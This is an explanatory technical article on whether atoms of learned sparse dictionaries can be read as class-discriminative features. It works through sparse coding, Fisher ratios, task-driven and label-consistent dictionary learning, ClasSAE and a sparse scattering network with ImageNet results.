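# Learned dictionary atoms as interpretable features: can the elements of a sparse code be read as class-discriminative directions?

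## Background: atoms, sparse codes and directions that separate classes

Dictionary learning methods, used in signal processing and machine learning, describe each piece of data as a weighted sum of a few vectors, called atoms, which are fitted to the data. The full set of atoms is the dictionary. In 1996, Olshausen and Field fitted a dictionary to small patches of natural images and obtained atoms shaped like short oriented edges, much like the patterns that some cells in the visual cortex respond to (Mairal, Bach and Ponce, *Sparse Modeling for Image and Vision Processing*, 2014). Engineers later used learned dictionaries to remove noise from photographs and to recognise objects. More recently, researchers have applied the method to artificial neural networks. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2026), a study of the language model Claude 3 Sonnet, points out that Olshausen and Field used the atoms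 as a model of neurons, whereas in the newer work the activity of the neurons is the data and the atoms are the unknowns.

Most dictionaries are trained to reproduce their data. Some are trained to help a classifier, and people tend to read their atoms as features that tell the classes apart. In *Deep Network Classification by Scattering and Homotopy Dictionary Learning*, Zarka, Thiry and colleagues (2019) trained one dictionary inside an image classifier and concluded that its atoms can be interpreted as "discriminative features". Whether that interpretation is right depends on what an atom does in a sparse code and what it means for a direction to separate classes.

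### Representations, atoms and codes

A layer of a neural network turns each input into a vector β, which lists the activations of the layer's units and is called the representation of the input. (β may also hold features that a fixed formula computes.) The dictionary is a matrix D whose columns D_1, …, D_M are the atoms, each with as many entries as β. By convention, atoms have length one. Otherwise, as *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (Dorrell, 2026) notes, one could lower any penalty on the weights by making the atoms longer and the weights smaller. Dictionaries usually hold more atoms than β has entries. A typical example in Mairal and colleagues uses 256 atoms for image patches of 10 × 10 pixels, which have 100 entries.

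A sparse code α assigns a weight to every atom, and most of the weights are zero. The weighted sum Dα = α(1)D_1 + … + α(M)D_M should come close to β. Finding the code with the fewest non-zero weights means searching through subsets of atoms, which is NP-hard in general and hopeless for large dictionaries. The usual way out is to penalise the sum of the weights instead of their number. With non-negative weights this gives the positive sparse coding problem:

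minimise ½‖Dα − β‖² + λ Σ_m α(m), subject to α(m) ≥ 0 for every m.

The first term is half the squared error of the approximation. The penalty adds the threshold λ for each unit of weight, however small the weight is. An atom's weight therefore stays at exactly zero unless moving it away from zero initially lowers the error term at a rate above λ. A penalty on the squared weights would not have this effect, because its rate of increase shrinks to zero as a weight approaches zero. It would produce many small weights instead of a few large ones.

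Zarka, Thiry and colleagues choose to impose the condition α ≥ 0 so that each atom can serve as a feature, which an input either lacks or has to some degree. But Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello point out in *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) that dictionaries with non-negative codes often contain both an atom and something close to its opposite, because one atom can no longer cover both ends of an axis.

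### Why a code is not a list of correlations

If the atoms are orthogonal, the problem can be solved separately for each atom. Each coefficient is the inner product of atom and input (their correlation, for short) minus λ, or zero if that is negative: α(m) = max(⟨D_m, β⟩ − λ, 0). This is one-sided soft-thresholding. The code can then be read as a list of how similar the input is to each atom, with the small entries removed. This reading fails when atoms overlap, even if there are only two.

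Let D_1 and D_2 be unit atoms with inner product 0.8, so the angle between them is about 37 degrees, and let the input be β = D_1 with λ = 0.1. The input's correlations with the two atoms are (1, 0.8). Thresholding each correlation separately would give (0.9, 0.7), but the sparse code is (0.9, 0).

We can check this using the residual, β − Dα = D_1 − 0.9 D_1 = 0.1 D_1. The optimality conditions that Mairal and colleagues derive, adapted to non-negative weights, require the residual to have correlation exactly λ with every active atom and at most λ with every inactive one. Its correlation with D_1 is 0.1, which equals λ, and its correlation with D_2 is 0.08, which is too small for D_2 to receive any weight. The objective is 0.005 + 0.09 = 0.095 at (0.9, 0) and about 0.354 at (0.9, 0.7), where the second atom increases the penalty and makes the reconstruction overshoot the input by a wide margin.

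So D_2 has a weight of 0 on an input with which it correlates at 0.8. Removing D_1 from the dictionary raises the weight of D_2 on the same input to 0.7. An atom's activity therefore depends on the input and the rest of the dictionary as well as on the atom itself. *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* (2026) gives the general rule. If the input is an exact sum of weighted atoms, projecting it onto one atom returns that atom's own weight plus interference, which is the sum of the other active atoms' weights, each multiplied by that atom's overlap with the first. In the example, the whole 0.8 is interference. Statisticians call correcting for this interference "explaining away", because a cause that accounts for the evidence makes other possible causes less credible. The survey *Representation Learning* (2012) describes it as a main strength of sparse coding,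 which can select the most suitable atoms and set the others to zero even when those correlate highly with the input.

The coherence μ of a dictionary is the largest absolute inner product between two different atoms. It is 0.8 in this example and 0 when all the atoms are orthogonal, and it is always above 0 when there are more atoms than entries in β.

### Directions that separate classes

Suppose that each input belongs to one of C equally frequent classes and that the representations have been shifted so that their overall mean is zero. Let β_c be the mean representation of class c. The within-class covariance Σ_W is the average of the classes' covariance matrices and describes how much members of the same class differ. The between-class covariance Σ_B is the average of β_c β_cᵀ over the classes and describes how far apart the class means lie.

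A linear classifier, which compares weighted sums of the entries of β, does well when the variation between classes is large relative to the variation within them. The Fisher ratio Σ_W⁻¹Σ_B expresses this, and its trace is the average over classes of ‖Σ_W^(−1/2) β_c‖². This is the mean squared distance of the class means from the centre, after the space is rescaled so that the average within-class spread is one in every direction. *Separation and Concentration in Deep Networks* (Zarka, Guth and Mallat, 2020) reports the trace and the error of a linear classifier on two image collections of ten classes each. On the raw pixels of MNIST, a set of centred handwritten digits, the trace is 19 and the error is 7.4%. On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs of animals and vehicles, the trace is 6.7 and the error is 60.5%.

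The same comparison works along a single direction v:

J(v) = (vᵀ Σ_B v) / (vᵀ Σ_W v).

A class-discriminative direction is one for which J(v) is large. It can differ from the direction that joins the class means. For example, suppose two classes in the plane have means (1, 0) and (−1, 0), and within each class the coordinates each have variance 1 and their covariance is 0.9. J is 1 along (1, 0), the direction that joins the means, and about 5.3 along (1, −0.9). The second coordinate has the same mean in both classes, so it is useless alone, but it shares most of its noise with the first. Subtracting 0.9 times the second coordinate from the first therefore cancels most of the noise.

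J detects only differences between class means. If two classes have the same mean but differ in spread, J is zero in every direction, even though a simple non-linear step such as taking absolute values can separate them. Sparse coding is also non-linear, so classes can be easier to separate in the code than in β.

### Two training goals

The sparse coding problem takes the dictionary as given. To learn one, somebody has to decide what the atoms are for.

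When the goal is reconstruction, training finds the atoms and codes that minimise the sparse coding objective summed over all the data, without using class labels. When the goal is classification, each input's code still minimises the same objective, but the code then goes to a classifier. Training adjusts the atoms, the threshold and the classifier together to lower the classification loss, which penalises wrong predictions. A large reconstruction error is therefore acceptable if the missing part of the input did not help to tell classes apart.

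Reconstruction and class separation can favour very different directions. In the two-class example, the line through the origin that best reconstructs the points in the least-squares sense runs along (1, 0.59), where the points spread most widely. J along this line is about 0.42, less than a tenth of its value along (1, −0.9). Most of the spread is variation that both classes share, and the reconstruction error counts it in full. A dictionary with enough atoms can cover the discriminative directions too, but then class structure emerges "only incidentally", as Stępień, Mazur and colleagues (2026) put it in *ClasSAE*. Their method adds the labels to the training of a sparse autoencoder.

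A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that learns to reconstruct another network's activations from a sparse code. Its encoder computes the code in a single pass, typically by applying a linear map and then setting most entries to zero. Its decoder adds up the atoms, which are the columns of the decoder matrix, weighted by the entries of the code.

Apart from the encoder, an SAE poses the same reconstruction problem, and Dorrell analyses SAEs through dictionary learning with non-negative codes and unit-length atoms. Sparse coding solves an optimisation problem for each new input, while an SAE computes the code in a single pass, which gives up some precision for speed according to *Compute Optimal Inference and Provable Amortisation Gap in Sparse Autoencoders* (2024). An encoder that compared the input with the two overlapping atoms themselves and subtracted 0.1 would return (0.9,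 0.7), the code that sparse coding rejects. A trained encoder can reduce the interference by comparing the input with other vectors, but a single pass does not in general reach the optimum. *Beyond SAEs* (2026) therefore drops the encoder and goes back to optimising the code of each input, to get dictionaries that are more consistent between training runs.

### Three claims behind one phrase

"Feature" is a loose word. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) finds it applied to single neurons, to linear directions and to components of circuits, and attributes the confusion to real disagreement about the right level of analysis. When somebody calls the atoms of a dictionary class-discriminative features, the phrase can carry any of three claims, each stronger than the one before:

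1. The dictionary as a whole keeps what separates the classes.
2. Each atom is tied to particular classes.
3. Each atom is a unit that the network uses and that a person can name.

Classification accuracy is evidence for or against the claim about the whole dictionary. A classifier trained on the codes, or on the approximations Dα, has a single accuracy that reflects all the atoms together and may reveal very little about any one of them. Suppose there are two equally frequent classes and 400 atoms whose weights vary independently. Each atom's average weight differs between the classes by only a fifth of its standard deviation within a class. If the weights are normally distributed, the best guess from one atom is right about 54% of the time. The sum of all 400 weights separates the class means by four standard deviations, and a guess from the sum is right almost 98% of the time. All the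 atoms together therefore distinguish the classes very well, although no single atom does so well enough to be called a class feature.

Linking atoms to classes therefore requires either measuring each atom or designing the dictionary to force the link. *Discriminative Bayesian Dictionary Learning for Classification* (2015) sorts earlier methods into those whose atoms correspond directly to class labels, those in which all classes share one dictionary and only the codes have to be discriminative, and hybrids with some atoms of each sort. A shared dictionary doesn't guarantee that any individual atom is linked to a class. An atom can also be linked to several classes. One that responds to fur, for example, could be used for many breeds of dog and cat, and Stępień and colleagues assign each atom to all the classes that use it.

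The claim about use and names requires still more evidence, and one half of it can be true without the other. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, a survey of how networks store more features than they have dimensions, note that a feature which people can describe well in words need not be one that the network uses. They grade claims about features on six levels. At the lowest, some decoder estimates the feature's value from the activations better than a predictor that does not use them. At the highest, an account in terms of features predicts how the network's internal workings and behaviour would change in cases the account was not fitted to. They warn that one level does not always imply the next. For instance, the values of features can be read off while the directions that generated them remain undetermined. Evidence of use has to come from intervention.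 *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) makes this part of its notion of a feature: if a structure in the activations corresponds to a concept, then strengthening or suppressing it should change the behaviour that goes with the concept.

If a classifier's only input is the sparse code, every prediction depends on the atoms, and the open questions are how much each atom contributes and whether anyone can name what it represents. An SAE, however, is usually trained after the network. The network computes its outputs without the SAE's atoms, so experimenters still have to show that it uses them at all.

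## How class labels shape a dictionary

Class labels can influence the atoms through a classification loss computed from the codes. Training then changes the atoms to improve the predictions, but nothing in the objective refers to the class of a single atom. Another approach adds a term to the objective that links particular atoms to particular classes. Both approaches produce what people call a discriminative dictionary, but only the second explicitly encourages individual atoms to be tied to a class.

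### A loss that acts through the code

The simplest way to classify with a dictionary is to train it for reconstruction and then fit a classifier to the codes. In *Supervised Dictionary Learning*, Mairal, Bach and colleagues (2008) instead trained the dictionary and classifier together, using two nested optimisation problems. The inner problem is to find the code of each input for a fixed dictionary. The outer problem is to adjust the dictionary and classifier to improve the predictions made from the codes.

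In this early version, the inner problem also depends on the label. For each possible label, the method computes the code that minimises the sum of the classifier's loss for that label, the reconstruction error and the sparsity penalty. A new image receives the label with the lowest sum. The outer problem is to make this sum low for the true label and high for the others. The atom updates hold the codes fixed, so active atoms move towards the part of the image that the true label's code failed to reconstruct and away from the parts that the wrong labels' codes failed to reconstruct.

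Holding the codes fixed is a shortcut, because the codes change as soon as the atoms do. Mairal, Bach and Ponce (2010), in *Task-Driven Dictionary Learning*, removed the label from the inner problem and took the change in the codes into account. In the notation used so far, their two problems are:

inner: α*(β, D) is the α that minimises ½‖β − Dα‖² + λ‖α‖₁ + ½λ₂‖α‖²

outer: choose D and W to minimise the average of ℓ(y, W, α*(β, D)) + ½ν‖W‖²

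Here y is the label, W holds the weights of a linear classifier and ℓ is the classification loss. The entries of α can be positive or negative, so the penalty ‖α‖₁ sums their absolute values. The small additional λ₂ penalty makes the code unique and stable. The reconstruction error appears only in the inner problem.

To solve the outer problem by gradient descent, one has to know how the code responds to a small change in the atoms. In general there is no formula for the code, and its entries can switch on and off. But suppose we know the active set S, meaning the atoms with non-zero weights, and the signs s_S of those weights. The optimality conditions then become ordinary linear equations, with the solution

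α_S = (D_Sᵀ D_S + λ₂ I)⁻¹ (D_Sᵀ β − λ s_S),

where D_S contains only the active atoms. As long as S and the signs stay the same, this expression changes smoothly with D and we can differentiate it.

The code can fail to be differentiable only at borderline inputs, where an inactive atom's correlation with the residual is exactly λ and the atom is about to enter the active set, or where an active atom is about to leave it. With a single unit-length atom, λ₂ = 0 and non-negative weights, the code is max(⟨D_1, β⟩ − λ, 0), and its only kink is at a correlation of exactly λ. If the inputs have a continuous distribution, borderline inputs have probability zero, so the average loss has a gradient even though the code of an individual input may not. Mairal and colleagues prove this for λ₂ > 0. They set λ₂ to zero in most of their experiments without harm, but in one experiment on compressed sensing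 the algorithm failed to converge with that setting.

### How the loss moves an atom

Three quantities determine the gradient for a single input. The first is the code α. Then there is the residual r = β − Dα, which is the part of the input that the code leaves out. Finally, there is a vector γ that carries the information from the label. It is zero for inactive atoms, and for the active ones it equals

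γ_S = (D_Sᵀ D_S + λ₂ I)⁻¹ ∇ℓ,

where ∇ℓ is the gradient of the classification loss with respect to the active weights. From the formula for α_S we can see what γ means: γ(m) is the rate at which the loss rises if atom m's correlation with the input rises and all the active weights readjust. The gradient of the loss with respect to the dictionary is −Dγαᵀ + rγᵀ, so a step of gradient descent changes atom m by a small multiple of

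α(m) Dγ − γ(m) r.

For an inactive atom both terms are zero, so the atom does not change. Labels can therefore change an atom only through inputs on which it is already active. This is one reason the initial dictionary matters. Mairal and colleagues start with a dictionary trained for reconstruction, because training with labels can give poor results when the initial dictionary is bad.

The term −γ(m) r moves an active atom towards the residual r when γ(m) is negative and away from it when γ(m) is positive. A negative γ(m) means that a higher correlation between the atom and this input would lower the loss, and moving towards the residual raises that correlation.

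The term α(m) Dγ moves each active atom in the direction Dγ, in proportion to the atom's weight α(m). Dγ is the gradient of the loss with respect to the input β, so it is the direction in which a small change to β would harm the prediction most. Moving the atoms this way helps because the inner problem subtracts Dα from β. If the active atoms contain more of the harmful pattern, the code readjusts as if the input contained less of it.

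A small example shows the effect of both terms. Suppose the dictionary has one atom, D_1 = (1, 0), and there are two inputs, (1, 0.5) from class A and (1, −0.5) from class B. With λ = 0.1 and λ₂ = 0, both have the code 0.9, so no classifier can tell them apart. Training for reconstruction would leave the atom where it is, along the component that the inputs share. Now add a logistic classifier that uses the code as the score for class A. It gives both inputs a probability of 0.71 of belonging to A, so γ is −0.29 for the input from A and 0.71 for the one from B. The residuals are (0.1, 0.5) and (0.1, −0.5), and the two steps add up to (0.34, 0.50). Scaling the atom back to length one leaves a rotation towards the second axis, the direction in which the classes differ. When the atom has turned 30 degrees, the codes are about 1.02 for the input from A and 0.52 for the one from B.

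With one active atom, the loss produces a class-discriminative direction, but with several the connection is weaker. Suppose two active atoms have inner product 0.8, and the classifier uses only the first one's weight. If the loss rises at rate 1 with that weight, then γ is about (2.8, −2.2). The loss moves the second atom almost as strongly as the first, even though the classifier ignores it, because increasing the second atom's weight reduces the first's. How far an atom moves depends on its effect on the whole code, which need not resemble a preference for one class.

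The outer problem also depends on the atoms only through the scores Wα. If two dictionaries give the same scores, they have the same classification loss, even if each atom in one responds to a single class and the atoms in the other respond to mixtures of classes. Only the small penalty on W could differ between them, and it does not specifically reward atoms tied to one class.

### Digits with and without labels

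Mairal and colleagues compared the two kinds of training on MNIST and on USPS, a smaller set of handwritten digits with 7,291 training images. They trained a separate dictionary and classifier to distinguish each digit from the other nine, and enlarged the training set with copies of the images shifted by one pixel. To learn a dictionary without labels, they trained it only for reconstruction and used the labels only to train the classifier. The table gives the test errors in percent.

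| Atoms per dictionary | 50 | 100 | 200 | 300 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, trained without labels | 5.27 | 3.92 | 2.95 | 2.36 |
| MNIST, trained with labels | 0.96 | 0.73 | 0.57 | 0.54 |
| USPS, trained without labels | 8.02 | 6.03 | 5.13 | 4.58 |
| USPS, trained with labels | 3.64 | 3.09 | 2.88 | 2.84 |

A dictionary of 50 atoms learned with labels did better than one of 300 atoms learned without them. The labels must have improved the dictionary, since fitting a linear classifier to fixed codes is a convex problem and a badly fitted classifier is therefore an unlikely explanation. Labels also reduce the number of atoms needed, because much of the input no longer has to be reconstructed. In *Multimodal Task-Driven Dictionary Learning for Image Classification*, Bahrampour, Nasrabadi and colleagues (2015) extended the method to inputs from several sources, such as different views of a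 face, and likewise found that compact task-driven dictionaries performed better than reconstructive ones.

How much class labels help depends on the task. In a test on paintings by Pieter Bruegel the Elder and imitations of them, Mairal and colleagues classified small patches as authentic or fake. Accuracy was 54.0% with the supervised dictionary and 51.9% with the unsupervised one, each with an uncertainty of about two percentage points. Patches from the two classes overlap so much that labels could improve the atoms only slightly, if at all. With a majority vote over the patches, the supervised method still identified the imitation in every test pair, while the unsupervised method failed on one.

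In the 2008 experiments, most of the improvement over a dictionary trained for reconstruction came from contrasting the classes, and fairly little from adding the correct label to the coding problem. On MNIST, the reconstruction dictionary had an error of 4.33%. Training that only lowered the total cost under the true label reduced this to 3.56%, and training that also raised the cost under the wrong labels reduced it to 1.05%. On USPS, the errors for the same three methods were 6.83%, 6.67% and 3.54%.

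*Supervised Dictionary Learning* also tests whether the dictionary is discriminative on its own or only in combination with its classifier. Mairal and colleagues trained ten dictionaries on USPS, one per digit, and discarded the classifiers. They then recoded all the images by ordinary sparse coding, without labels, and trained new linear classifiers on these codes. The error was far lower than with dictionaries trained for reconstruction, so the atoms had kept class information that a new classifier could use. But each new classifier used all the atoms of a dictionary together, so the test supports a claim only about the whole dictionary, not about individual atoms.

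Inspecting atoms by eye can also fail to show how class labels changed them. In the same work, Mairal and colleagues trained dictionaries of 64 atoms to distinguish patches of two textures, using a richer classifier that combines the code with the input itself. With 30,000 training patches, the error was 18.99% after training for reconstruction and 14.26% after discriminative training, although the two dictionaries looked quite similar. The classifier and the use of labels during coding also changed, which may explain part of the difference in error.

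### Unrolling the sparse coding algorithm

The gradient above assumes that we have the exact sparse code. An alternative, called unrolling, is to run a fixed number of steps of a sparse coding algorithm and differentiate through the steps. For non-negative codes, a standard algorithm starts with α = 0 and repeats the update

α ← max(α + η Dᵀ(β − Dα) − ηλ, 0),

where η is a step size. The update compares each atom with the current residual, adjusts the weights accordingly, subtracts a constant and sets negative weights to zero. This is a linear map with a constant added, followed by max(·, 0), which is just what a layer of an ordinary neural network with rectified linear units computes. Ten updates thus make a network of ten layers in which the same D appears in every layer. Backpropagation, the usual method for computing gradients in neural networks, adds up the contributions of all the layers.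 No formula for the exact code is needed, and a classifier can be placed on top and trained along with D.

For the two overlapping atoms from the previous section, the exact code of the input β = D_1 with λ = 0.1 was (0.9, 0). The approximation with η = 0.5 gives (0.45, 0.35) after one update and about (0.77, 0.12) after ten. The weight of D_2 first reaches zero at the 21st update. The exact gradient would not change D_2 on this input, but the gradient through a ten-layer network does, because D_2 is still active in the last layer. The loss therefore adapts the atoms to the codes that the network computes, which may be less sparse than the exact codes.

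Zarka and colleagues trained the dictionary of their image classifier by unrolling, and stacking several unrolled dictionaries gives a deeper network. Neither step changes what the loss depends on, so atoms still receive their gradients through the code, according to how they affect the final prediction.

### Attaching labels to atoms

Other methods try to specify which atoms should serve which class. An early line of work builds on K-SVD, which alternates between coding the data with a limited number of active atoms and updating the atoms one by one. Discriminative K-SVD (D-KSVD) adds the squared error of a linear classifier to the reconstruction error. According to the review *Supervised Dictionary Learning and Sparse Representation* (2015), this does not ensure that the dictionary itself is discriminative, and label-consistent K-SVD (LC-KSVD) was designed to do so. It assigns every atom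 to a class and defines an ideal code for each training input, with ones for the atoms of the input's class and zeros for the rest. With three classes and two atoms per class, the ideal code for the first class is (1, 1, 0, 0, 0, 0). LC-KSVD then penalizes the difference between this ideal code and a linear transformation of the actual code.

*On the Equivalence of the LC-KSVD and the D-KSVD Algorithms*, by Kviatkovsky, Gabel and colleagues, proves that LC-KSVD's extra penalty adds nothing to D-KSVD if every class has the same number of atoms and both algorithms start from the same dictionary. With p atoms per class, the ideal code is the class label repeated p times. The transformation in the penalty can then consist of p copies of the classifier, which makes the penalty equal to p extra copies of the classification error. LC-KSVD with weight a on the penalty and b on the classification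 error therefore gives the same dictionary as D-KSVD with weight pa + b on the classification error. So although each atom is assigned a class in the formula, training ties it to that class no more strongly than a classification loss would. If an atom does match its assigned class, this may be partly because LC-KSVD usually starts by joining small dictionaries learned from one class each.

*Fisher Discrimination Dictionary Learning for sparse representation*, by Yang, Zhang and colleagues, ties atoms to classes by dividing the dictionary into one block of atoms per class. According to *Learning a low-rank shared dictionary for object classification* (2016), the objective requires the whole dictionary to reconstruct an input of class c well, the block for class c to do so on its own, and the other blocks to contribute little. A further term makes codes similar within each class and moves the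 average codes of different classes apart, following the same idea as the Fisher ratio. The objective thus favors atoms in the block for class c that are useful for that class and contribute little to reconstructing others.

Strict blocks are a poor fit when classes share many patterns, because every block then needs its own copy of them. *Learning a low-rank shared dictionary for object classification* therefore adds a block that all classes can use. ClasSAE, a newer method, learns how many classes should use each atom.

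### ClasSAE

Stępień and colleagues published ClasSAE in October 2026. It trains a sparse autoencoder together with a feature-class affinity matrix, which has a row for each atom and a column for each class. An entry A(m, c) close to 1 links atom m to class c, and an entry close to 0 means there is no link.

The method fixes the total number of links between atoms and classes, because without a limit the simplest solution would be to connect every atom to every class. The main experiments use 16,384 atoms and 1,000 classes, with an average of 40 links per atom. Training determines how the total is divided, so one atom can have a budget of a single class and another a budget of a hundred. Within each atom's row, a smooth version of "keep the largest entries" selects the classes. For a row of trainable scores v_1, …, v_C and a budget b, it finds the threshold t at which the values ψ((v_c −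 t)/τ) add up to b, where ψ is a smooth curve rising from 0 to 1. With a small τ, nearly all of these values are close to 0 or 1, but they still have gradients.

An additional loss, the agreement loss, connects the table to the encoder. For each input and each class c, the method computes

s_c = (1/k) Σ_m p_m A(m, c),

where k is the number of active atoms and p_m is close to 1 if atom m is among them and close to 0 otherwise. So s_c is approximately the share of active atoms that have a link to class c. If an image of a Siamese cat activates eight atoms and six of them have links to that class, the share is 0.75. The simplest form of the loss rewards a high share for the true class. The default form also compares the true class with all the others, as an ordinary classification loss does. Training minimises this loss, with a weight of 0.2, together with the reconstruction error.

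The loss counts which atoms are active and ignores how strongly, so one very large activation cannot dominate the result. The atoms linked to a class need not all be active on every member of it. If a class has 40 linked atoms, an image that uses only eight of them can still have a share of 1. Gradients change the table to match the active atoms, and they change the encoder so that atoms linked to the true class rank higher among the activations. The changes to the encoder let the labels alter the dictionary itself, which would not happen if the table were fitted to a finished SAE.

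For the simplest form of the loss and a fixed encoder, Stępień and colleagues derive the best possible table. It links atom m to class c whenever the average share of class c's selections that goes to atom m exceeds a threshold, which is the same for all atoms and classes. Specialist atoms, which few classes use, get a budget near 1, and shared atoms get larger budgets. If every input has the same number of active atoms, the condition is that P(active | c) is large enough. It can also be written as a cutoff on pointwise mutual information, the logarithm of P(active | c)/P(active), but this doesn't make it a test of selectivity, because each atom's cutoff contains the same P(active), which cancels. An atom that was active on every image would pass for all 1,000 classes without distinguishing any of them. The default loss counteracts this by comparing classes, though the derivation no longer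 applies to it exactly. With either loss, a link means that a class uses the atom, not that the atom singles out the class.

One image containing a Siamese cat and a Staffordshire terrier shows the difference between specialist and shared atoms. Stępień and colleagues trained ClasSAE on the vision model DINOv3's representations of image patches, giving each patch the label of its whole image. An atom linked to the Siamese cat, with a budget of 1.0, was active on a sharply defined region of the cat. An atom with a budget of 8.0 was also active on the cat, but less precisely.

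### What ClasSAE gains and loses

The main experiments use CLIP embeddings of ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. CLIP is a model trained to match images with captions. About 380 atoms are active per image. ClasSAE has three variants. The soft and hard variants both keep the largest activations in each batch of images but differ in how gradients reach the encoder, while the L1 variant uses a sparsity penalty. As a control, Stępień and colleagues trained the soft variant on randomly shuffled labels. They also trained ordinary SAEs without labels and linked their atoms to classes afterwards. In the table below, BatchTopK is the ordinary SAE that selects active atoms in the same way as the soft variant, and the standard SAE uses a sparsity penalty.

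| Method | Variance explained | Match on new images | Accuracy | Edit, 20 atoms | Edit, 600 atoms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BatchTopK | 0.973 | 0.410 | 0.2% | 0.450 | 0.051 |
| Standard SAE | 0.899 | 0.555 | 76.0% | 0.428 | 0.432 |
| ClasSAE, shuffled labels | 0.977 | 0.017 | 0.1% | 0.453 | 0.052 |
| ClasSAE, soft | 0.934 | 0.822 | 75.0% | 0.082 | 0.513 |
| ClasSAE, hard | 0.910 | 0.847 | 78.9% | 0.064 | 0.517 |
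| ClasSAE, L1 | 0.864 | 0.851 | 79.9% | 0.011 | 0.474 |

The labels clearly worsen reconstruction. The soft variant leaves 6.6% of the variance unexplained, compared with 2.7% for BatchTopK. The shuffled control does slightly better than BatchTopK, so the worse reconstruction comes from the real classes and not from the added mechanism. However, every atom in the three variants is active on at least some validation images, whereas 29% of the atoms in BatchTopK never are.

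The column "match on new images" gives the average cosine similarity between the links learned in training and links computed independently from the validation images. ClasSAE's atoms have class labels because the training objective required them, so their presence is not a discovery about CLIP or photographs. But the labels also fit images the model has not seen, which is informative because the similarity falls to 0.017 with random labels.

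Stępień and colleagues measure accuracy by predicting the class with the highest share s_c, without training a separate classifier. The hard and L1 variants do best, but the standard SAE, trained without labels, reaches 76.0% and beats the soft variant. Much of the link between atoms and classes can thus arise from reconstruction and sparsity alone, at least in CLIP's embeddings. BatchTopK reaches only 0.2%, hardly better than guessing, probably because its codes are poorly suited to this scoring rule. A reconstruction that explains 97% of the variance is unlikely to have lost nearly all information about the classes.

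The last two columns test the effect of removing atoms. Each of 50 classes has a linear probe, a small classifier that detects the class. The experimenters remove the 20 or 600 atoms most closely tied to a class and measure how much more this damages the probe for that class than the other probes. With 600 atoms removed, the three ClasSAE variants score higher than all the ordinary SAEs. With 20 removed, they score far lower than BatchTopK and the standard SAE. Stępień and colleagues explain that their method needs more atoms to represent a class. Attaching labels to atoms therefore does not concentrate a class in a handful of them. The set-up is consistent with this, since 40 links for each of 16,384 atoms, spread over 1,000 classes, make about 655 atoms per class.

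However, these hundreds of atoms are not interchangeable. In another experiment, Stępień and colleagues trained one classifier for all the classes and weakened each atom according to how strongly it was tied to a target class. They then repeated the edit after shuffling the strengths among the same atoms. In all three variants, accuracy on the target class fell by at least 80 percentage points more with the correct strengths than with the shuffled ones, while accuracy on the other classes dropped by at most 2.3 points. For the best ordinary SAE, the difference between correct and shuffled strengths was 22 points.

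## The sparse scattering network and the claim that its atoms are discriminative features

Unlike ClasSAE, the sparse scattering network that Zarka and colleagues presented at ICLR in 2020 has no term in its objective that ties atoms to classes. They trained its dictionary on a classification loss alone and still described each atom as a discriminative feature. They wanted an image classifier simple enough to analyse mathematically but about as accurate as a deep network. Every prediction passes through the network's single dictionary, so we can trace the reasoning from the experiments to the claim about atoms.

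### From an image to a sparse code

The network begins with a scattering transform, which applies fixed wavelets to the image. A wavelet is a short oscillating pattern with a particular scale and orientation. Its response is strong where the image contains a matching edge or texture. As Oyallon, Zagoruyko and colleagues (2018) explain in *Scattering Networks for Hybrid Representation Learning*, averaging these responses directly would give zero, because positive and negative values cancel. The transform therefore takes absolute values or sets negative values to zero, then averages the results over a window of about 16 pixels. The averages hardly change when an object moves by a few pixels or deforms slightly.

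Averaging also loses detail. The transform recovers some of it by applying a second round of wavelets to the unsigned responses before averaging them. Further rounds would add little. Bruna and Mallat found in *Invariant Scattering Convolution Networks* (2012) that, for a collection of photographs at the scale used here, the plain averages and the first two rounds together hold 99.4% of the energy (the squared size of the coefficients).

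Zarka and colleagues use four scales and eight orientations. In the first round they also keep four phases, versions of the same wavelet with its ripples shifted. Each colour channel then has 1 plain average, 4 × 8 × 4 = 128 first-round coefficients and 384 second-round coefficients (6 pairs of scales times 64 pairs of orientations). The three colour channels together give 1,539 numbers at each position of a 14 × 14 grid, all computed without any training.

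A linear map L then reduces the 1,539 numbers to 256, which form the representation β at that position. In the settings that Zarka, Thiry and colleagues published as *Code implementation of paper*, L also uses the eight neighbouring positions. Each of the 196 positions has its own β and its own sparse code, and all positions share one dictionary of 2,048 atoms. An atom therefore responds to a patch of the image, even though the class label applies to the whole image.

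Twelve unrolled layers compute the code. Layer n performs the update

α_n = max(α_{n−1} + Dᵀ(β − Dα_{n−1}) − λ_n, 0).

This algorithm differs from the unrolled algorithm of the previous section in its threshold λ_n, which starts near the largest correlation between β and any atom and falls by a constant factor at each layer until it reaches λ. At first only the best-matching atoms can become active. By the time the threshold is low enough for others, the active atoms have already accounted for part of the input. Homotopy methods approach the solution in this way, through a series of easier problems.

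The two atoms with inner product 0.8 show why lowering the threshold across layers helps. If the input is β = D_1 and the threshold falls from 1 to 0.1 over twelve layers, D_2 never becomes active and the last layer gives the exact code (0.9, 0). With a fixed threshold, the coefficient of D_2 took 21 updates to return to zero. In the trained network, the code after twelve layers has a relative squared error of 0.02, compared with 0.45 for the fixed-threshold algorithm, even though the atoms overlap far more than the convergence theorem of Zarka and colleagues allows.

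The network rescales the codes, averages them over blocks of 5 × 5 positions, and passes them to the classifier. The classifier is an ordinary neural network with two hidden layers of 4,096 units, modelled on the final layers of AlexNet, the leading image classifier of 2012. Training adjusts L, the dictionary D, the threshold λ and the classifier together. The dictionary has only about 0.5 million learned parameters, while L has 3.5 million and the connections between the classifier's two hidden layers alone have almost 17 million.

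Zarka and colleagues require the coefficients in the code to be non-negative because they want to read the atoms as features. If coefficients could be negative, an atom could add its pattern to one patch and subtract it from another, so a coefficient of large magnitude could mean either the pattern or its opposite. They chose this constraint before training, so although it makes an atom easier to interpret as a feature, it is not evidence that the feature separates classes.

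### Results on ImageNet

Zarka and colleagues trained the network on 1.2 million ImageNet photographs and tested it on 50,000 others. Top-1 accuracy is the percentage of images for which the classifier's first choice is correct. Top-5 accuracy is the percentage for which the correct class is among the five with the highest scores.

| Input to the classifier | Classifier | Top-1 | Top-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
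| Scattering coefficients | linear | 26.1 | 44.7 |
| Sparse code α | linear | 51.6 | 73.7 |
| Scattering coefficients | two hidden layers | 42.0 | 65.3 |
| Approximation Dα | two hidden layers | 56.9 | 79.3 |
| Sparse code α | two hidden layers | 59.2 | 81.0 |
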